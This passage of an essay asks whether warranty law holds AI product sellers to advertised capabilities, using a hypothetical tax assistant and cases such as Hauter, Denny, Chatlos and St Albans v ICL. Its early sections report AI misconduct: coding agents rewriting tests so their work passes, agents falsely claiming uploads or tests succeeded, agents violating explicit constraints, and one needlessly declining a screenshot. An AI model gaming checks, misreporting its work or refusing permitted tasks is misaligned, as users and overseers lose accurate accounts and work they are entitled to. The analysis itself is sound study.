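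Brennan groups hallucination with the hat, flattery, and coding agents that rewrite a test so their program passes, as cases where the system could have behaved differently and training rewarded the wrong thing. This is convincing for the rewritten tests, since leaving a test alone requires no special skill. For hallucination, Brennan relies partly on the claim that patterns inside a model that are associated with lying become active when it invents an answer. The essay gives no source for this claim, but the argument needs it, or something like it, to show that the model can tell when it is making things up. Brennan also allows that a coding agent may be sincerely trying to help but not understand that the user wants to keep certain files, and Christiano would call that agent aligned.

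One reader of the essay objected that the concept was too vague. If these examples count, the reader asked, why isn't every departure from ideal behaviour an alignment issue, including bugs in "old school" software? The reader thought alignment became worth studying because it referred to a new kind of failure, in which a machine is actively hostile, and that most of Brennan's examples don't involve a hostile machine.

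The Codex test answers part of this objection. An ordinary program with a bug usually cannot produce the right output until somebody rewrites it, so the test does not count it as misaligned. But the test does not require hostility, so a model that guesses birthdays because guessing earned points in training can count as misaligned. The label does not indicate how dangerous the model is.

### Failures in real coding sessions

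Records of ordinary use are much harder to interpret than experiments, in which researchers can choose the prompts and repeat them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this difficulty in 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with AI agents that edit files and run commands. The study defined misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. An AI model searched the sessions for such episodes, and a further automated check removed those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Human experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

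Tang and colleagues then had the AI model label the form and the cause of each episode. These are some of the labels, which can overlap:

| Label | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| The agent reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% |
| The agent wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| The cause could not be determined from the record | 26.85% |

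This definition mixes inability with misalignment, because a developer will object to bad work whatever the reason for it. An agent that attempts the right task but writes faulty code may be unable to do better. An agent that makes a broad change after the developer asked for a minimal one could probably have made the minimal one. Other violations are harder to classify, because agents sometimes lose track of instructions from earlier in a session. The broad definition makes sense for Tang and colleagues, who wanted to know what goes wrong for developers in practice, but it means that the 16,118 episodes are not a count of misalignment in the Codex sense.

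The cause labels don't reliably show whether an agent could not do a task or merely did not. The most common label, at 36.49%, is that the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received, which leaves open whether it could have followed it. For faulty code and for inaccurate reports, the cause was unclear about half the time. People also find these judgments difficult. Two researchers who separately labelled the causes of the same 100 episodes agreed on 65% of them.

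Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less frequent per message that developers sent. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses of the project and actions beyond the request made up a falling share of the episodes, while constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a rising share. The rise for inaccurate reports is less certain, because it is statistically significant for all sessions combined but not for code editors or command-line tools alone, the two kinds of software that Tang and colleagues studied.

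Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code, which automatic tests can measure, more reliably than it rewards obeying constraints or reporting honestly. If so, the pattern resembles the one Kalai and colleagues describe for guessing. But these are shares of a shrinking total, so a rising share does not necessarily mean that such failures became more common. The models and the mix of users also changed during the period.

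Because the study relies on objections, it misses small bugs that developers fix without comment, and so probably undercounts faulty code. It would also miss any failure that the user cannot recognise. Software developers can often see within minutes that a program does not work, but the bakery owner cannot check her tax return this way. Researchers who applied the same method to her session would conclude that she was satisfied.

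### What a user or a court can find out from the output

The owner can learn a little by asking the same question again. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, the disagreement alone showed that it was guessing. A tax assistant that gives a different figure each time is unreliable, whatever the cause. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of reliability, because a model using the wrong method may well get the same wrong figure every time.

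An assistant's statements about what it can do or has done are poor evidence of its abilities. Tang and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool for doing so, and others that claimed uploads or tests had succeeded when they had not.

A court could go further and have an expert run the tests that Chen and colleagues describe. The expert would need the same version of the model that the owner used, the company's hidden instructions to it, and the tools and settings it had that day. Even then, the tests would settle the matter only if the expert got the right figure with a better prompt, which would show that the model had the ability. If the expert failed, the company could say that the model was unable to do the job, and the owner could say that the expert had not tried hard enough.

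The people best placed to bring out a latent capability work for the company that sells the assistant or for the model's developer. If inability excused the seller, it would have a reason not to look hard for the capability. The owner doesn't need access to the model to prove what the advertisement promised and that her return was wrong.

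## When does warranty law require a product to do what the buyer was led to expect?

The bakery owner could base a warranty claim on any of the three kinds of promise in the Uniform Commercial Code, each with its own conditions. None of them requires her to explain why the tax assistant fell short. The drafters wrote these rules for goods, and courts disagree about whether they also cover software, but the cases about goods show how the rules work.

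### Facts and sales talk

Under section 2-313 of the code, a seller's statement of fact, promise, description or sample creates an express warranty if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use a word like "guarantee" or intend to give a warranty. Praise and statements that purport to be only the seller's opinion don't create one.

In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the Supreme Court of California applied this section to the Golfing Gizmo, a golf trainer made of a ball on a long cord, which the user tied to an elastic cord between two pegs in the ground. The carton and instruction booklet carried the words "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player". Louise Hauter bought one for her 13-year-old son Fred, who set it up as instructed and took a normal swing. A safety engineer testified that Fred's club caught the cord and the ball looped round and struck his temple.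 Fred suffered brain damage.

A jury found for the manufacturer and the seller, but the trial judge overrode the verdict, and the state supreme court agreed with the judge. It held that the words on the carton described an important characteristic of the product and were therefore a statement of fact. If they had been mere sales talk, which lawyers call "puffing", the sellers would not have been liable for them. The opinion collects examples of both from earlier cases and from the Gizmo's own packaging and catalogue:

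| Statements of fact | Sales talk |
|---|---|
| The Gizmo is "completely safe" | After a few hours with the Gizmo, "you'll be challenging Jack Nicklaus" |
| A vaporizer is "practically foolproof" | A jukebox is a "good machine" |
| A car's windshield is "shatterproof" | A mobile home will "last a lifetime" |
| Tires are "safe" within stated limits | A fertilizer will make a vineyard more productive |

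Most of these are easy to classify because a buyer can check whether a windshield shatters but not whether a jukebox is "good". The 1924 fertilizer decision is harder to explain, since a grower could measure the harvest. The California court noted that judges had since narrowed what counts as puffing and read sellers' broad claims more generously to buyers, so a modern court might well treat the fertilizer claim as a statement of fact. By this standard, "prepares and files small-business tax returns" is a statement of fact about the assistant, while "like having a tax genius in your pocket" is puffing.

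The Gizmo's sellers also argued that they had meant the ball was safe only if the player hit it properly. On a parallel claim for misrepresentation, the court answered that what mattered was "not what a seller intended, but what the consumer reasonably believed", and it rejected the same argument under the warranty rules. The Gizmo was for beginners, and its instructions explained what would happen when they hit the ball badly. A promise that covered only good shots would have excluded the bad shots that beginners often hit and needed protection from. A drawing of a golfer using the Gizmo correctly was not enough to limit the promise.

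### Does the buyer have to rely on the statement?

Before the code, a buyer had to prove she had relied on the seller's promise. Section 2-313 replaced this requirement with the phrase "basis of the bargain", and lawyers have argued about its meaning ever since. According to the drafters' official comments, the buyer need not show any particular reliance, and a seller who wants to take a statement out of the agreement needs "clear affirmative proof".

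The legal scholar Robert D. Brain (2020) describes three readings of the phrase in *The Unnecessary Implied Warranty of Fitness for a Particular Purpose*. Many courts still take it to require reliance. Courts in Alabama and Virginia have held that the buyer need not show reliance. Under the third reading, the law presumes reliance and the seller may try to disprove it. Brain cites *Hauter* for this reading, but the California court expressly left the question open because Fred had read the safety claim and relied on it.

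The disagreement would matter if the bakery owner had subscribed on a friend's recommendation and never seen the company's advertisements. In a state that requires reliance, she would probably lose her express warranty claim. In other states she might keep it, on the theory that the seller is bound by its description whether or not a particular customer read it.

### The ordinary purpose

Section 2-314, on merchantability, applies only if the seller is a merchant who deals in goods of the kind sold. Among other things, it requires goods to be "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used" and to match any promises on the container or label. The Gizmo failed the first standard because it was dangerous to the unskilled golfers it was made for, and the second because the promise on its carton was false.

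Merchantability guarantees only a minimum level of quality, not that a product will meet a buyer's every expectation. But it depends on the product's ordinary purpose, and a seller's marketing can define that purpose in a way that counts against the seller.

Ford's Bronco II was a small utility vehicle with a high centre of gravity and a narrow track, which helped it cross rough ground but made it more likely to roll over on a road. Nancy Denny braked hard to avoid a deer, the vehicle rolled over, and she was severely injured. Ford argued that it had designed the Bronco II for off-road use. One of its engineers testified that he would not recommend the vehicle to someone who mainly wanted a passenger car.

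In its marketing manual, however, Ford told sales staff to present the Bronco II as suitable for commuting and for suburban and city driving, and predicted that the four-wheel drive would appeal to women worried about driving their children in snow. Denny and her husband had bought theirs because they expected four-wheel drive to be safer, and had no interest in driving off-road.

The jury found that the Bronco II was not "defective" under strict product liability, a tort claim that does not require proof of carelessness. It also found that Ford had breached the implied warranty of merchantability. *Ramifications of Denny v. Ford Motor Co.* (Ausili, 1999) reports that the jury set the damages at $3 million and held Denny 60% responsible for her own injuries, which left an award of $1.2 million. Ford appealed, arguing that the defect and warranty findings contradicted each other.

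In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.* (1995), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that a product can breach the implied warranty even if its design is not defective under strict liability. Strict liability for a bad design depends on weighing the product's risks against its usefulness. Jurors consider how useful the product is to the public and to the individual user, how likely it is to cause injury, whether a safer design would have worked at a reasonable price, how aware the user could be of the danger, and whether the manufacturer could spread the cost of a safer design. The warranty claim doesn't involve this weighing and depends on whether the product was minimally safe for its expected purpose.

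The Bronco II's off-road ability could therefore count in Ford's favour on the tort claim. A juror could reasonably think that this ability outweighed the risk of rollovers but that the vehicle was still unsafe for the daily driving Ford had sold it for. The court stressed that such a split would be unusual. It arose here because Ford had marketed the vehicle for a different purpose from the one that justified its design.

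Of these cases, this one has the clearest statement that inability is no defence. The court described the warranty claim as "true 'strict' liability", because the buyer can win regardless of whether a better design was feasible or the manufacturer acted reasonably. Ford would have been liable for selling its off-road vehicle as a commuter car even if no engineer could have built a vehicle that was both good off-road and stable on the highway.

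The court answered a general question of New York law. It left the federal courts to decide whether this jury's findings were consistent, given the instructions it received.

Judge Simons, who dissented in *Denny*, thought it illogical to find the vehicle reasonably safe for all foreseeable uses but unfit for its ordinary one. The jury's instructions on strict liability covered every intended or reasonably foreseeable use, which obviously includes ordinary driving. The majority seems to answer him by explaining that the tort test allows a benefit in one use to make up for a danger in another, while the warranty test does not.

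According to Ausili, most courts and scholars nevertheless agree with Simons that buyers' expectations should not be a separate test of whether a design is dangerous. They mainly object to using a contract rule in personal injury cases. Simons thought the expectations test was appropriate for commercial sales, so his dissent would not have helped a company that sold the bakery owner a tax assistant and caused her financial loss but no other harm.

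### A pan for a 25-pound turkey

Three years later, in *Castro v. QVC Network, Inc.* (1998), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Denny* to a roasting pan. The shopping channel QVC wanted a large roaster for a Thanksgiving promotion. The manufacturer, T-Fal, had none big enough for a turkey, so it asked its French parent company for one. The parent supplied an all-purpose dish designed without handles, and two small handles were added for the American market. QVC advertised the pan as suitable for a 25-pound turkey.

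Loyda Castro roasted a 20-pound turkey in a pan with handles so small that she could grip each with only two fingers. When the turkey tipped towards her, she lost control of the pan, and the hot fat burned her foot and ankle.

The trial judge considered the strict liability and breach of warranty claims "virtually the same" and instructed the jury only on strict liability. The jury found for QVC and T-Fal. The Second Circuit ordered a new trial on the warranty claim because the jury could have thought that a pan also good for casseroles, cutlets and cookies was useful enough overall but still unsafe for roasting a 25-pound turkey. The court did not itself find a breach of warranty.

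QVC and T-Fal argued that the pan had only one purpose, cooking. The court pointed out that Ford could equally have said that the Bronco II had only one purpose, driving. Without the advertisement, a seller could always describe a product's purpose so broadly that one failure would look minor. A television presenter had recommended this pan for a very large turkey, so "cooking" is too general a description of its purpose.

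The evidence in *Castro* included an internal T-Fal sheet that described the pan's uses to QVC's sales staff. The Second Circuit noted that customers never saw the sheet, so it could not have shaped their expectations, but it helped explain what the television demonstration meant. An AI company's internal sales material could help a customer in court in the same limited way.

### The buyer's particular purpose

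The remaining warranty, in section 2-315, is fitness for a particular purpose. The buyer must be relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose or supply suitable goods, and the seller must have reason to know of that reliance and of the buyer's purpose at the time of the contract.

The official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with the version Congress enacted for Washington, D.C. in 1963, explain these conditions. A seller has "reason to know" the buyer's purpose if the circumstances should have made it obvious, so the buyer doesn't have to prove that the seller actually knew it. The buyer must also actually rely on the seller's judgment. A buyer who insists on a particular brand is not doing so, though one who accepts the seller's recommendation of a branded product may be.

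The comments use shoes to distinguish a particular purpose from an ordinary one. People generally use shoes for walking on ordinary ground, so shoes that fall apart on the pavement are unmerchantable. If a seller knows that a customer has chosen a pair for climbing mountains, and the shoes are fine on the pavement but useless on a mountain, the seller has broken only the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose.

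Taking care is no defence under this warranty either. According to a case note that the Hawaii State Legislature prints under the section, a seller of a defective product is liable even if it did not detect the defect. Steve Hedley's *Fitness for the buyer's peculiar purpose* (1996) recounts an older English case, *Frost v. Aylesbury Dairy Co.* (1905), in which a dairy sold milk infected with typhoid, which killed the buyer's wife. The court held the dairy liable even though it had taken all reasonable care.

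### Purposes that nobody disclosed

British law has a very similar rule, and British judges have decided cases in which the goods were unsuitable for a reason neither side knew about.

In *Griffiths v. Peter Conway* (1939), a woman ordered a made-to-measure coat of Harris tweed, a coarse woollen cloth, and developed dermatitis from wearing it because her skin was abnormally sensitive. The English Court of Appeal held that the seller was not liable, because she had not told the seller that the coat was for someone with such skin. Hedley calls this reasoning "sophistry", since she had made it clear that she would wear the coat herself and could not have disclosed a sensitivity she did not know about.

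The result in *Griffiths* depended on her skin being unusual. In *Grant v. Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the British Empire, held a shop liable to a doctor in Adelaide who developed dermatitis from woollen underwear. The trial judge had found that the doctor's skin was normal. A buyer's unusual sensitivity also doesn't excuse the seller if the goods are bad for everyone. Lancashire County Council, in notes on the law of sale, contrasts *Griffiths* with a case that a mink farmer won over contaminated herring meal, which was seriously toxic to mink and mildly toxic to other animals.

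The leading modern case, *Slater v. Finning Ltd* (1996), went to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, on appeal from Scotland. A marine engine dealer had fitted a new camshaft, the part that opens and closes an engine's valves, in the Slaters' fishing boat. It wore out quickly, and so did two replacements of the same model. Hundreds of other engines used that model without trouble. After the Slaters sold their engine, it covered thousands of miles in another boat with no camshaft problems.

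The trial judge concluded that vibration from a source outside the engine had damaged the camshafts. Nobody ever identified the source. The Slaters claimed about £662,500 but lost at every level and had to pay the dealer's bills.

Hedley thinks this outcome fair but hard to reconcile with the statute. The Slaters had relied on the dealer's skill, and the camshafts did not work in the boat for which the dealer had supplied them. In his view, the Lords had accepted, without saying so, something close to a defence that the seller could not have known about the problem. He suggests a narrower rule that would fit most of the cases. Under it, the buyer's reliance does not extend to a peculiarity that no reasonable seller could anticipate, provided it clearly belongs to the buyer or the buyer's property. The typhoid was in the dairy's milk, so the dairy remained liable although it too could not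 have known.

The principle that inability is no defence is slightly less absolute than it sounds, because what a seller could have known may affect which purpose it has promised to serve. Once that purpose is settled, it doesn't matter whether the seller could have prevented the failure.

Hedley's rule doesn't settle cases where the buyer's needs and the seller's goods are both normal but incompatible. A case summarised in Humphreys' *Sale of goods* settles some of these. A buyer used valves with a brand of plastic piping, but the valves were incompatible with the piping's adaptors. The seller knew that the buyer was using this piping, so the buyer had made the purpose known without having to state it. Under British law, the seller could then avoid liability only by proving that the buyer had not relied on the seller's skill or that such reliance was unreasonable.

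An advertisement can also remove the protection that *Griffiths* gives to sellers. A law report on the hair dye Melereon quotes a full-page 1938 advertisement promising that the dye would not harm "the most sensitive skin" and needed no preliminary tests. A seller who makes that promise has little basis for objecting that a customer did not mention her sensitive skin.

### Is fitness really an express promise?

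Brain argues that the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose should not exist, because every case under it is really a case of express warranty. He imagines a diver shopping for a watch. In one version, the owner recommends the Acme 200 and says that it stays watertight down to 200 feet, and the diver says that this is just what she needs. In the other, she first says that she needs a watch that is watertight to 200 feet, and the owner then recommends the Acme 200. Under current law, the first conversation creates an express warranty and the second an implied warranty of fitness. Brain calls the distinction "nonsense", since the diver leaves with the same understanding of what she has bought either way.

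Whether a warranty counts as express can decide who wins. In Brain's other example, the owner of a dry-cleaning shop asks for a heating system that runs on spare steam from his existing equipment, and the seller recommends one that needs more steam than the equipment can produce. Because the buyer mentioned the requirement first, a standard clause in the contract may defeat his claim. The same clause would have had no effect on an express warranty.

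Brain also appeals to history. In *Jones v. Bright* (1829), the English case that lawyers usually credit with establishing the fitness warranty, a shipowner needed copper for the underside of his ship. A mutual acquaintance told the manufacturers what the copper was for, and they replied, "we will supply him well". The copper lasted four months instead of the usual four or five years. Three of the four judges said the manufacturers had given an express warranty, and the fourth thought it didn't matter whether the warranty was express or implied.

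The watch example is persuasive, and it is hard to see why the diver's rights should depend on who mentioned 200 feet first. Brain's argument is weaker when nobody mentions the requirement. Section 2-315 covers a seller who only has reason to know the buyer's purpose, like the seller of the valves. Brain could reply that conduct can communicate a promise, and that the law treats promises implied from conduct like spoken ones. But "express" means little if it covers a promise about a requirement that neither side has put into words.

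*Jones* also supports Brain's argument less than the judges' wording suggests. On its own, "we will supply him well" is about as vague as "good machine", which the California court classed as sales talk. The reply became a promise about copper for ships only because the manufacturers had just heard what the copper was for. That supports Brain's view that a court should read both sides of the conversation together, but it also shows why judges wanted a rule that starts from the buyer's purpose.

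Brain's proposal would also change the role of reliance. A diver who had already decided on the Acme 200 has no fitness warranty today, because she did not rely on the shop owner's judgment. In a state that does not require reliance for express warranties, Brain's approach might give her a warranty. He seems right about buyers who state a need and receive a recommendation, but the separate fitness warranty is still useful when the seller has to infer the buyer's purpose.

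### Which of the assistant's failures break a promise?

Variants (a) and (b), in which the return contains a wrong figure, are the same case under an express warranty, because the company stated that its assistant can prepare small-business returns and the bakery's return was wrong. It does not matter whether the model was unable to apply the rule, as in (a), or merely guessed, as in (b).

The company's best argument is that it promised to prepare returns but did not promise that they would be perfect. This argument has some force, because the company gave no accuracy guarantee like Magnetic's. But a customer who reads the advertisement would reasonably expect a return she can file, and the company did not say that the assistant handles only easy rules. A promise that covered only easy returns would exclude the customers who most need help, much as a golf trainer that is safe only for people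 who can already play would exclude beginners.

Merchantability is less certain. An assistant that cannot apply a tax rule many small businesses need is unfit for its ordinary purpose. But if the rule is obscure and the assistant gets nearly everything else right, it may well meet the minimum standard despite this wrong return.

The difference between (a) and (b) would matter in a tort claim that weighed risks against usefulness, because one factor is whether a better design was available. In (b), the engineers found one when they asked the model for every step of the worksheet. This factor resembles Leike's question of whether the system could have done better. But even in (a), the owner could argue that a better design would have warned her that the figure was unreliable.

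Suppose instead that the assistant failed because of something very unusual about the bakery's affairs. The company might compare the bakery to the *Aquarius II*, but that argument is weaker for a tax assistant than for a camshaft, because finding out what is unusual about a client is a large part of preparing a tax return. Hedley similarly says that a buyer pays partly for the seller's knowledge of at least the more usual peculiarities.

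The low valuation in variant (c) probably breaks no warranty. The company never said that the assistant could value businesses, and valuation is not an ordinary purpose of tax software. The owner thought of asking for one only after she had subscribed, so the company had no reason to know of this purpose when she made the contract. She would have a much better claim if the company had trained its sales staff to present the assistant as a source of general financial advice, the way Ford's manual presented an off-road vehicle as a family car.

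In variant (d), the company promised that the assistant would file the return, but the assistant did not file it. This breaches the express warranty whether the assistant lacked a working connection to the tax authority, received a false confirmation from another program, or displayed "Return filed" knowing that this was false.

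## Do these warranties reach software and AI services?

The Uniform Commercial Code's warranties cover sales of goods, which the code defines as movable things. The bakery owner opened an account on a website, uploaded her records and got back a digital document that a model had produced on somebody else's computers, so the company could argue that it sold her a service and that the code does not apply.

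Whether software counts as goods or a service matters because a seller of goods promises a result, while a provider of services, such as an accountant, usually promises only reasonable care. If a careful accountant still gets a tax return wrong, the client has no claim unless the accountant promised more.

The difference between variants (a) and (b) matters under a standard of care, as in a tort claim. A careful company would probably have found the better prompt that variant (b) needed. In (a), the owner would have to argue that a careful company would have tested the tax rule and warned her. She would need evidence about the company's testing, which a warranty claim doesn't require.

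The standard is even more lenient for some professionals. When a patient sues a doctor for malpractice, the jury considers only whether the doctor departed from customary practice in the field. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi would extend this standard to software developers but not yet to the people who build AI models, because society does not depend on AI as it does on software or medicine. He prefers strict liability for them for now, though his reason will weaken as more people come to rely on AI.

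A provider of services can also promise a result. In *MT Højgaard v. E.ON* (2017), a contractor designed and installed the foundations of an offshore wind farm. It took reasonable care and followed the international design standard that the contract required, but an equation in the standard contained a serious error, and the foundations began to fail soon after completion. A technical section of the contract also required a design that would ensure a 20-year lifetime. The UK Supreme Court held the contractor to that promise and made it pay the repair cost of about €26 million. A company that promises correct tax returns and relies in good faith on a flawed model is in a similar position if the promise is part of its contract.

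### Software in American courts

In *Advent Systems Ltd. v. Unisys Corp* (1991), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that software is a good under the code. The dispute arose because Unisys agreed to sell a document management system made by Advent, a British firm, in the United States and dropped it within months to develop its own, not because the software was faulty. The agreement covered hardware, software licences, training and marketing help, and the trial judge decided that the services predominated. A jury awarded Advent $4.55 million for breach of contract.

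Unisys, the party accused of breaking the contract, wanted the software to count as goods because the code requires certain sales contracts to be in writing. It argued that this one was unenforceable because it stated no quantity. The Third Circuit agreed that the code applied but rejected that defence, and ordered a new trial of the contract claim.

The court distinguished the intellectual work of creating a program from the program in tangible form, which it compared to music on a compact disc, where the disc is a good even though the musicians' artistry is not. Courts have found custom software harder to classify. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Be Wary of Warranties for Software Design*, which uses California law as its example, courts tend to treat packaged software as a good and software designed from scratch as a service. *Proposal for Security Interests in Intellectual Property*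 reports that courts mostly classify even custom software as a good.

The tax assistant is a standard product, which helps the bakery owner, but *Advent* relied on software being in a tangible form, and an online subscriber receives no copy. Taken literally, this reasoning would let a company avoid the code by moving the same program from a disc to a website, although its customers would expect the same of it. A court could instead apply the warranty rules by analogy. The drafters' comments on express warranties allow for this, since they say that warranties need not be confined to sales.

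### The computer that lost track of the parts

The best-known American case on software that could not do the promised job began in 1974. Chatlos Systems, a New Jersey manufacturer of equipment for telephone cables, wanted a computer to manage its growing business. A salesman from National Cash Register (NCR) learned how Chatlos worked and recommended a system for six functions: accounts receivable, payroll, order entry, inventory deletion, state income tax and cash receipts. NCR said the system would save labour, solve Chatlos's inventory problems and be "up and running" within six months.

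The hardware arrived in December 1974. By March 1975 only payroll worked. Chatlos had bought the computer largely to keep track of its parts, but the system stored several parts in one section of a disc, and when NCR's programmer tried to delete one part from the inventory, he erased the others in that section. He told his superiors that the existing software was insufficient and recommended a more advanced machine, but they refused to supply it. After a failed demonstration and a further extension, NCR got the state income tax program working in September 1976. Chatlos refused to let NCR install anything else and sued.

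In *Chatlos Systems, Inc. v. National Cash Register Corp* (1979), the federal trial court in New Jersey held that a computer system sold with programming services counted as goods, and that NCR had broken its express warranties and the implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. The judge refused to create a new tort of "computer malpractice". He also found no fraud, because NCR had sincerely expected to succeed and its statements were "overly optimistic". In rejecting the fraud claim, he considered testimony from Chatlos's own expert that 40% of all computer installations fail, but this didn't excuse the breach of warranty.

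The contract limited NCR's obligation to correcting errors, and NCR kept trying to correct them. On appeal, in *Chatlos Systems, Inc. v. National Cash Register Corporation* (1980), the Third Circuit held that this limit no longer applied after such a long delay. It reasoned that the buyer's loss is the same whether the seller fails despite diligent efforts or through negligence.

The code's formula for damages is the value that the goods would have had as warranted, minus the value of the goods that the buyer accepted. It sounds simple, but the judges in this case produced three different answers:

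| Calculation | Value as warranted | Value as delivered | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 1979 | $75,783.31 | $18,630.55 | $57,152.76 |
| Trial court after the first appeal | $207,826.50 | $6,000.00 | $201,826.50 |
| Dissenting appeal judge, 1982 | $46,020.00 | $7,000.00 | $39,020.00 |

The trial judge first calculated damages from the price Chatlos had agreed to pay, including bank interest and a service contract. The judge valued what was delivered at $6,000 for the hardware plus one-sixth of the total for the payroll function. The Third Circuit told the judge to start from fair market value instead. That helped Chatlos a great deal, because its expert had estimated the cost of buying any system that could perform all the promised functions.

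In *Chatlos Systems, Inc. v. National Cash Register Corporation* (1982), NCR objected that the second award replaced a Ford with a Rolls-Royce, since the system's price had been only $46,020. The majority instead compared the system to a machine that is warranted to lift 1,000 pounds but lifts only 500. The price of a machine that does lift 1,000 pounds is a good guide to the faulty machine's value as warranted. NCR had promised "specified capabilities", not merely a particular model of computer.

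Judge Rosenn, dissenting, thought Chatlos had bargained for a cheap system and was receiving the value of an expensive one. He pointed to testimony that other manufacturers' computers could run the same programs and sold for $35,000 to $40,000 in 1976. If that is right, a working system was worth far less than $207,826.50. The majority's principle is persuasive, but its figure is less so. The majority itself said it might have chosen a different value if it had tried the case. NCR had offered no expert evidence on the market value of a computer that could do what NCR had promised.

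The final award excluded consequential damages, which are the further losses that a failure causes. The trial judge originally awarded $63,558.16 for these, including $45,000 in wages for two employees whom the computer should have made unnecessary, the time of two managers, and lost profits from having too many or too few parts in stock. The contract ruled out such damages, and the Third Circuit enforced that clause between two businesses. NCR still paid much more, because the loss of value alone was over four times the contract price.

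Suppose the bakery owner paid $300 for a year of the tax assistant, the service she received was worth $100, and one that could do the advertised job would cost $900. On the majority's approach, her damages would be $800. If the price is the best evidence of value, as Rosenn thought, her damages would be $200. Late-filing penalties would be consequential damages, which she could recover only if the contract did not validly exclude them.

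### A wrong number in St Albans

The case closest to a wrong figure on a tax return comes from England. The computer company ICL supplied St Albans council with a system for the community charge, a local tax on adult residents often called the poll tax. In December 1989, the software reported a relevant population of 97,384.7 instead of 94,418.7. The council therefore overestimated the number of people it could charge by 2,966 and set the tax too low.

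In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), the Court of Appeal held ICL liable. The council could recover £685,000, mostly because the inflated population figure had increased what it owed the county council. It could not recover the £484,000 it had failed to collect from residents, because it had collected that sum the following year.

ICL argued that the council knew the system was still in development and had accepted it "bugs and all". The Court of Appeal replied that this knowledge did not entitle ICL to supply software that "cannot perform the function expected of it" at that stage of development. A court could give a similar answer to a company that labels its tax assistant a "beta" but tells customers to file their returns with it.

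The court relied on an express term of the contract, so it didn't have to decide whether software is goods. One of the judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, gave his opinion anyway. He compared a program on a disc to a car repair manual. A manual with wrong instructions is defective, and so is a disc that carries a faulty program. But he thought a program without a disc is not goods. An ICL employee had brought the disc to the council and loaded the program himself, so the statutory promises of quality and fitness didn't apply.

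Glidewell limited the effect of this distinction by adding that the common law would imply a similar promise into a contract for a program alone, unless the contract provided otherwise. The program would have to be "reasonably capable of achieving the intended purpose". In *Kingsway Hall Hotel v. Red Sky* (2010), the High Court held that an off-the-shelf hotel booking system had breached the implied terms of quality and fitness.

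English courts kept the distinction between discs and downloads, according to *Supply of Software not Sale of Goods*, published by the technology lawyers' association SCL. In 2018 the Court of Appeal applied it to rules that protect commercial agents (Brick Court Chambers, *Court of Appeal determines that electronically supplied Software is not "Goods"*, 2018). In the same dispute, the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead in 2021 that supplying software electronically for a fee can be a sale of goods under those rules if the customer gets a permanent licence, which a yearly subscription would not provide.

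### Laws written for digital products

The UK and the EU have since passed laws under which consumers don't need to show that software is goods. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a separate chapter on digital content, and EU Directive 2019/770 covers both digital content and digital services. Their tests resemble the American warranties:

| | Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Directive 2019/770 |
|---|---|---|
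| Description | The content must match it | The content or service must match the description in the contract |
| Ordinary purpose | Part of "satisfactory quality" | It must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use that type of product |
| Particular purpose | The consumer made it known before the contract, and could reasonably rely on the trader | The consumer made it known, and the trader accepted it |
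| Public statements | They affect what quality a reasonable person would expect | They affect what performance a consumer may reasonably expect |
| Later changes | The modified content must still pass these tests | The product must conform throughout a subscription |

Under the Directive, a trader is bound by advertising and other public statements made by itself or by companies earlier in the supply chain, which could include a model's developer. The only exceptions are if the trader shows that it neither knew nor could reasonably have known of the statement, that the statement had been corrected by the time of the contract, or that it could not have influenced the purchase. American courts disagree about whether a buyer has to prove reliance on an advertisement, but under the Directive the trader has to disprove it.

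Under UK law, a consumer's rights still depend on whether an online assistant counts as digital content or a service. If it is a service, the company owes only reasonable care, although what it told the consumer about the service can become a binding term. The Directive applies the same tests to both but excludes professional services that a person mainly performs, even with digital tools. So a consumer whose accountant uses AI may have weaker rights than one who uses the AI directly.

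Neither law helps the bakery owner, because both protect consumers and she bought the assistant for her business. The Directive lets EU countries extend its protection to small companies. India's Consumer Protection Act also covers products and services, and Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, think its definitions are broad enough to cover AI. For example, they say a chatbot that misinforms customers about a refund policy could be a deficient service. But the Act does not cover free services, and its product liability rules exclude purely commercial or economic loss.

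Changes during a subscription are a serious problem for AI products, because a company can replace the model or reduce what it does overnight. In 2026 two users of the AI search company Perplexity filed a proposed class action, alleging that it draws customers into fixed-term contracts and then "dramatically" cuts their services partway through the term without notice, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*. The alleged cuts illustrate a weakness in the American formula, which compares values when the buyer accepts the goods. A tool that worked well on the first day but lost half its functions in the sixth month does not fit this formula well.

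Under the Directive, a trader may make changes beyond those needed to keep the product in conformity only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader gives clear notice. If a change has more than a minor negative effect, the consumer can usually end the contract within 30 days. When a service fails to conform for part of the contract, the consumer may get a price reduction for that period. If a subscriber paid €240 for a year and the service lost 60% of its value for the last six months, the reduction would be 60% of €120, or €72. Unlike the award in *Chatlos*, a price reduction cannot exceed the price, although national law may allow damages as well.

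### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have also begun to consider whether a chatbot is a "product" in tort law. This question is separate from whether software is goods, so a court could answer the two differently.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service. A federal judge in Florida allowed the product liability claims to proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the lack of a reliable age check. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

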